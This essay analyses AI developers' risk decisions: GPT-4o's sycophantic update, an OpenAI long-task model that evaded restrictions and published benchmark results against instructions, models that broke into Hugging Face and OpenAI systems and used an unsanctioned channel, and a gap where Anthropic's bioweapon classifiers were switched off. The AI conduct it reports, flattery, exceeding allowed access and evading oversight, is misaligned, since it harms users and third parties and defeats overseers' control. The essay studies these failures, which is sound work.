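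Anthropic eventually relied on safeguards instead of secrecy. It publicly released a successor, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. Fable 5 routes high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology to a different model.

The restriction was a sound precaution given the evidence available in April. The dangerous ability was well documented, the people best placed to use it for defense kept their access, and the restriction was short. A general release could have been justified by tests showing that safeguards reliably stopped offensive use, or by proof that attackers could already get an equally capable model.

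However, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card, and the card's formal assessment was that catastrophic risks remained low. Cyberattacks are not among the policy's threat models, so reviewers who followed only the policy would have had no reason to hold the model back. Anthropic's staff used their own judgment well, but without a published threshold, outsiders could not check whether the restriction should continue.

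### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained in May that the update had done well in its automated tests and that a small group of users who tried it had liked it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, though its researchers were already studying related problems. Its reviewers trusted the good measurements over a few people's impressions, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

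Reviewers mistakenly treated users' approval as evidence that the update was not too flattering, even though flattery makes users more likely to approve. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reviewers had thought there was a 20% chance that the update was too flattering, and that 90% of overly flattering updates get good ratings from users, compared with 70% of other updates. Good ratings would then have raised the chance of a problem to about 24%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of overly flattering updates and 15% of others, their unease would have raised it further, to about 56%. A few doubtful testers can therefore be better evidence than thousands of satisfied users.

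Reviewers shouldn't let every doubt block a release, though. If each of 20 testers has a 5% chance of disliking a harmless update, and they judge independently, at least one will object 64% of the time. In this case, the testers' unease was a good reason to spend a week writing a test for flattery. The delay would have done little harm because nobody urgently needed a change to the model's personality. A clear failure on that test would probably have stopped the release.

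The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI had revised ten days before the update, did not help here because it covers only severe harm. A company needs other rules for faults that are less serious but reach hundreds of millions of people. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence rested on judgment and the measured results looked good.

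### OpenAI's long-running model

The unreleased model that OpenAI trained for long tasks had obvious value. In May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model also got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, so OpenAI paused staff access to it.

The earlier tests missed this partly because OpenAI had designed them for models that work for shorter periods. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something seriously wrong in each hour of work. Twenty tests of one hour each would find nothing 98% of the time, but a 100-hour task would go wrong about 10% of the time. The real difference may be larger, because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Its safeguards also tended to check one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody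 would have approved.

OpenAI could have anticipated some of this. It had built the model to keep trying for a long time, so its reviewers knew that short tests did not match the intended use. A few long trial runs, with someone judging each run as a whole, would have been the most useful extra evidence. Approving limited use was still reasonable because the company expected its tests to be incomplete, watched the model, and was able to stop it.

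The damage was small but could not be fully undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the benchmark results that the model had published against instructions, but other entrants had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cited the model's work.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a replayed model does not always misbehave in the same way again. OpenAI had also seen no serious evasion in several weeks of renewed use. It deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, then adjusted them to interrupt less. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can inspect it and let the model continue, so OpenAI can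 learn how often the pauses are unnecessary.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on July 20, the same day its investigators connected the company's models to the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, and gained access to other companies' services.

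OpenAI has given two explanations for the lack of monitoring. Pachocki said the company had underestimated the model. In its August 18 post, OpenAI wrote that it had focused monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The attack happened during tests of hacking ability, which OpenAI apparently considered less risky.

Both explanations point to the same error. A company tests a model's hacking ability because it doesn't know how strong that ability is, so it shouldn't rely on a low estimate when deciding how closely to watch the test. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) had warned four years earlier that developers cannot predict a large model's specific abilities. OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards during the test, since it can't measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to attack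 anything. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which need not make the model less capable.

OpenAI also had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw models communicating through a channel they were not supposed to have and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity by the models. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.
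- On July 5, after the models' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security investigation. Staff closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know about the models' communication channel or understand its significance. By then the company had seen its long-running model get around the restrictions on an internal test.

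OpenAI had reason to pause one test and investigate, even without predicting the attack. An internal team had already seen models reach the internet without permission, which is evidence of behavior and not just of ability, and a pause would have caused little disruption. It would be unfair to expect the staff on call in June to predict that a group of models would attack another company, since the incident surprised even one of the outside investigators, who called it "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response."

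Monitoring would also have been cheap. OpenAI estimated that it requires roughly 20% extra computing, which would add about $200,000 to a $1 million test. If an escape would cost $100 million in damage and lost research time, and monitoring would prevent half of all escapes, then monitoring would be worth its cost if the chance of an escape were above 0.4%. After the events of May, it would have been hard to argue that the chance was lower.

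OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but this claim may itself be biased by hindsight. During the investigation, OpenAI had improved its monitoring to detect the kinds of behavior involved, so the monitors that existed in July might have done worse. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had dismissed the one in June.

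Outsiders still know little about why the staff dismissed it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's technical report for including none of its employees' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, investigated separately, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period excludes the decisions in May, June and early July. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the staff had a sensible reason to continue, lacked information that a colleague had, or felt pressure to finish the test.

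The failure went beyond one team's judgment. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both later disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so developers seem to have trusted their test environments too much.

In Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI judged the risk only once, at the start of the test, and should have reassessed it each time the models gained a new ability.

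### Anthropic's classifier gap

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, a precaution it took before it was sure the models were dangerous. But The Next Web reports that, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms through which contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. During those eleven months, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted to make a weapon.

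Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while the gap was open. The report rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the contractor platforms as a possible route to misuse. In August, Anthropic revised the February rating to low.

Evidence that a classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests doesn't apply to routes where the classifier is off, and an attacker needs only one such route. Mowshowitz writes that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them instead. The lack of alerts from the platforms wasn't evidence of safety either, because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of suspicious conversations.

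Anthropic could have found the gap with a simple check. Staff could have listed every route people used to reach the models, then tried each one with a harmless test message that the classifiers should block. If any message got an answer, the February reviewers would have known that a safeguard their argument relied on was missing.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. That model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and making a weapon would take sustained help.

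That conclusion is plausible, but the search had a weak point. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, and their requests would have looked like part of the job. Only 30 of the 378 conversations were read, and although all 30 were clean, more than 30 of the full set could still have been bad at the usual 95% confidence level. Reading all 378 would have taken little work compared with the uncertainty it would have removed.

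This was a serious failure, even if it did no harm, because reviewers could easily have checked for it. It would have been no more serious if the search had found a terrorist. Anthropic rightly wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

### Why missed hazards leave more evidence

When a company approves a dangerous model, the harm may leave victims, damaged systems and records that investigators can study. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood published 91 pages, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. If a company withholds a model that a biologist would have used to develop a vaccine, nobody writes a report about the missing vaccine, and the biologist may not even know what she missed.

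| Decision | What people see if the model was dangerous | What people see if it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Possibly an incident, with victims and records | Ordinary use without serious harm |
| Block | No harm from the model | No harm from the model |

When a company blocks a release and no harm follows, it can't tell from that alone whether the block prevented harm or was needless. People argued over which was true of GPT-2, and some evidence came only from the Brown graduates' copy and OpenAI's own gradual release.

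Missed hazards are more likely to come to light than needless blocks, which can distort what a company learns from its reviews. Suppose that over several years a company misses 5 hazards and imposes 20 needless blocks. If 80% of the missed hazards come to light but only 5% of the needless blocks do, the company will know about 4 missed hazards and 1 needless block. It will probably conclude that its reviews are too lenient, although it imposed four times as many needless blocks as it missed hazards. That conclusion might still be right if each missed hazard did far more harm than each needless block, but the company would need to estimate the harm from both to find out.

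Commercial pressure pushes reviews toward approval, because a sales team knows exactly which product it could not sel​l and will say so. But lost sales are a poor measure of what the public lost. A restriction on a popular entertainment feature might cost the company more than one that stops a small group of researchers from studying a disease.

Missed hazards can stay hidden too. The classifier gap went unnoticed for eleven months, and Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. According to The Next Web, no rival has published a comparable account of gaps in its own safeguards. Other companies may have fewer gaps, or they may not have looked for them or disclosed them.

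The simplest way for a company to find needless restrictions is to have experts read a sample of the requests that a safeguard blocked and count the harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts, wrote more detailed exceptions for benign work and retrained its classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless questions about biology. Anthropic could measure this error because people had actually sent the requests that the classifier blocked.

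When a company withholds a whole model, there are no requests to count, but limited access can supply some evidence. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, which gives a rough idea of what defenders outside the program were missing.

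## Who judges the evidence and when it is judged again

For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The company used their answers as its main evidence that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR studied the same survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the risk.

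People can disagree like this in good faith, but a developer judging its own model has money at stake and also writes the definitions it applies.

### The company's stake in the answer

The commercial pressure to release models will probably grow as AI companies sell shares to the public, which Anthropic filed to do in October 2026. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think this gives the company wide leeway in measuring the benefit. One, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, and asks whether companies will rethink their guardrails as competition increases. The legal form does give a company some justification for being cautious. Anthropic warns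 investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

Reviewers' judgments depend on how risk tiers are defined as much as on the reviewers' motives. In a review of OpenAI's openly downloadable gpt-oss models, METR (2025) noted that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for placing a model in the High tier, such as which experts the model would have to outperform. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and more. Such a process lets reviewers discount a bad test, but outsiders can't tell whether two models with similar results were treated the same way.

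Anthropic publishes a changelog with its policy, so its revisions are easier to examine.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently now prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability did not call for stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
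| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Weapons misuse is likelier through a widely usable jailbreak than through theft by a few employees |
| July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress does not meet the threshold for automated research | The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The May 2025 change looks the most self-serving, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first applied that standard to a model. The company's reason is plausible for biological weapons, but the timing makes it hard to know whether Anthropic would have reached the same view a year earlier.

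An example shows how the July 2026 change works. Anthropic measures AI progress partly by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. If the normal rate is a ninefold increase each year, twice that rate is 81-fold (9 × 9). Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI research tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since 3 × 3 is 9, but the model does not cross the threshold because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend may continue instead of accelerating. That fits the threshold's purpose, but it also means that AI could account for half of AI progress without any model crossing the threshold. An outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report becomes compulsory only once a model crosses it.

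Critics object that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic replies that it always meant to revise the policy, and a first draft does deserve correction. If the company had kept its original rule on self-copying, it might have imposed expensive safeguards on models that did not need them. Anthropic's board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic could add a simple protection by reporting how its current models would fare under both the old and the new wording, so that readers would know whether a revision had changed any model's status.

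### METR's review of the automated research claim

In the February report, Anthropic claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and it used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. Most of the automated tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on the survey.

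METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the claim. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees would have chosen it even if each had put the chance at 40%.

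Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that the company pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

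Checking only the worrying answers can make a company miss more hazards, even when nobody feels any pressure. Suppose a test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, and a company uses it on 20 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones. The test misses 2 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 8 of the harmless ones. If the company repeats the test only after an alarm and accepts the second result, false alarms fall from 8 to about 1, but missed hazards rise from 2 to almost 4. The company could have learned more by also questioning a few of the employees who gave reassuring answers.

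One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic nonetheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant fault, because an accurate summary would have reported 15 answers and one missing answer.

METR also criticized the wording of the survey. The opening described the survey as a main input for "ruling out" the threshold or finding that the model had reached it, and the questions in the key table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see". In METR's experience with controlled trials of programmers, people are also poor judges of how AI affects their own work.

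The argument also had problems that better survey questions would not have fixed. Anthropic had considered only full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could run every experiment while people still chose the research direction, and progress might then speed up enough to create the same danger as full automation. Anthropic also had not explained why models would automate AI research before dangerous work in other fields.

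METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right rating by a method that could easily have given a more dangerous model the same rating.

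METR wrote the second version of its review assuming that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and specify that the question concerned only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. These corrections would make the report more accurate, but METR still found the evidence inadequate. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%", along with measures that might show acceleration earlier, such as research spending and efficiency gains.

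The review took about two months. By the time METR published it in May, Anthropic had already announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it removed nothing.

### What outside assessors could see in late 2026

Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested models and had little access to the companies' own records. In mid-2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that testers had received early versions of o3 and the final candidates for release. OpenAI reported the testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

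In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to private evidence about its safety decisions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything that bears on these decisions, so it wants outsiders to examine the private evidence and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators who have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

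Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

In the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers advance. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing.

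Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. A second group with the same access could show how much the conclusions depend on the reviewer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced with four organizations on November 16 are narrower. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out most of the terms.

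| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to that of staff risk assessors | Anthropic can redact evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Restrictions on staff interviews and on publishing what staff say |
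| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, results and documents for six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without further definition | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

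Apollo's terms show how such limits could affect a finding. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored a serious alert. Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.

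In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to interview employees. She values those interviews because employees can point out what assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

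The four projects could still produce useful evidence about OpenAI's models. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor working under Transluce's terms would have been unlikely to discover why staff dismissed the June alert before the Hugging Face attack.

Evaluators also have incentives, because developers choose who gets access and an organization that criticizes a developer harshly may worry about losing it. It helps if several organizations have access and each discloses the limits it worked under, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four developers. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

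### When a decision needs more than the executives

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a Risk Report, but the board and the trust must approve it too if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. If Anthropic also considers industry-wide risk high, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

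The argument that other developers' models would create much of the danger anyway deserves the extra scrutiny, because every developer can make it at once and it depends on facts about rivals that a company may not know. However, Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and the executives who decide whether to proceed may not agree that marginal risk plays a "major" role in it. The trust could test this by removing every reference to competitors and treating the role as major if the remaining argument would no longer justify the decision.

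The trust elects and can remove most of the board but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, so its power is indirect. Its trustees have no financial stake. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its approval is therefore more a check on the executives' motives than a second technical opinion.

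The trust can get a technical opinion by requesting an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

### Staff who disagree

Employees may know that a test was poor or that a safeguard is not running long before an outside assessor does. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible violations anonymously and choose among several recipients. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

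These rules work best for a clear breach, such as a missing safeguard. An employee who thinks a "low" rating should be "medium" has not found a violation. For that kind of disagreement, Anthropic collects internal criticism of each draft Risk Report and sends it to the executives, who must share it with the board and trust. At least 200 employees see the full text. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could see it, but they now receive a version with some redactions. The company made this change to protect highly sensitive information as it grew, but fewer people can now spot an error in the most sensitive parts.

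A written channel does little if people are afraid to use it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni called the stated reason a pretext and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

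OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to decide who is right.

The three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know what they can disclose may avoid assessors altogether. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing rules on what staff may tell each assessor and naming someone who can approve doubtful cases in advance. It also needs a way for staff to appeal if that person refuses.

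### What should reopen a judgment

A risk rating depends on a model's abilities, its safeguards and who can use it, so even a fair rating goes out of date as these change. Reviewers should decide beforehand what would make them reconsider. Otherwise people will notice mainly the evidence that supports the release or restriction they already want.

| New evidence | Usual effect on the estimated risk | What to check |
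|---|---|---|
| The model completes a dangerous step that it used to fail | Up | Whether the test conditions resemble real use |
| A safeguard turns out to be missing or easy to evade | Up, even if nobody has exploited it | Which earlier conclusions relied on it |
| A similar model at another company causes harm | Up | Whether the company's own records show similar behavior |
| A careful trial finds that the model gives little help | Down, for models of similar ability | How large an effect the trial could have missed |
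| A safeguard withstands skilled attackers | Down | Whether it covers every route to the model |
| Months of use pass without an incident | Down, sometimes only slightly | Whether anyone would have noticed one |

The last row can mislead reviewers most easily. A quiet period, like a clean audit, is reassuring only if the company would probably have noticed a fault. If it would have noticed only one time in 20, six months without a report give almost no reason to relax a safeguard.

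Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a new model its staff are using could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed publicly. This prevents the company from using a much riskier model for months without telling anyone why it considers the risk acceptable.

The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, not when staff start using the model. If staff began on March 1 and Anthropic made the determination on April 15, it could publish on May 15, 75 days into the model's use. Anthropic could close this gap by setting a date for the determination before staff receive access. Anthropic also decides what counts as "significantly" greater, and the deadline for internal models does not cover chemical or biological weapons.

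Risk Reports, due every three to six months, provide a second check. In each one, Anthropic must discuss whether the decisions it has made since the last report to deploy its riskiest internal models still look reasonable given what it has learned. Few other procedures require a company to reconsider an approval when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

A risk that reviewers have set aside is easier to forget, because no test or safeguard keeps it on anyone's agenda. It needs a named owner with the time to follow the evidence and the authority to bring the risk back to the reviewers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July and gave biological and cyber risks to separate senior staff. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its leaders for cybersecurity, biology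 and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Separate owners can work well for those areas, but someone also has to own the risks that fall between them, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to copy itself.

The owner also needs a review date, since some evidence arrives too gradually to trigger a review. The date should depend on how fast the relevant ability is improving. If cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI's forecast assumed, they grow about 2.4-fold in six months and nearly sixfold in a year, so annual reviews would be too infrequent.

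For the hypothetical pathogen threat, reviewers might record that biologists have described the steps involved but nobody has tested the model on them. They could make the head of biological testing responsible for reviewing the risk in three months, or sooner if any model completes one of the steps with harmless substitutes. They should also decide what happens if the review is late. A sensible default would be to hold back the next, more capable model until the review is done. Restrictions need a date too, after which the company must justify them again or lift them.
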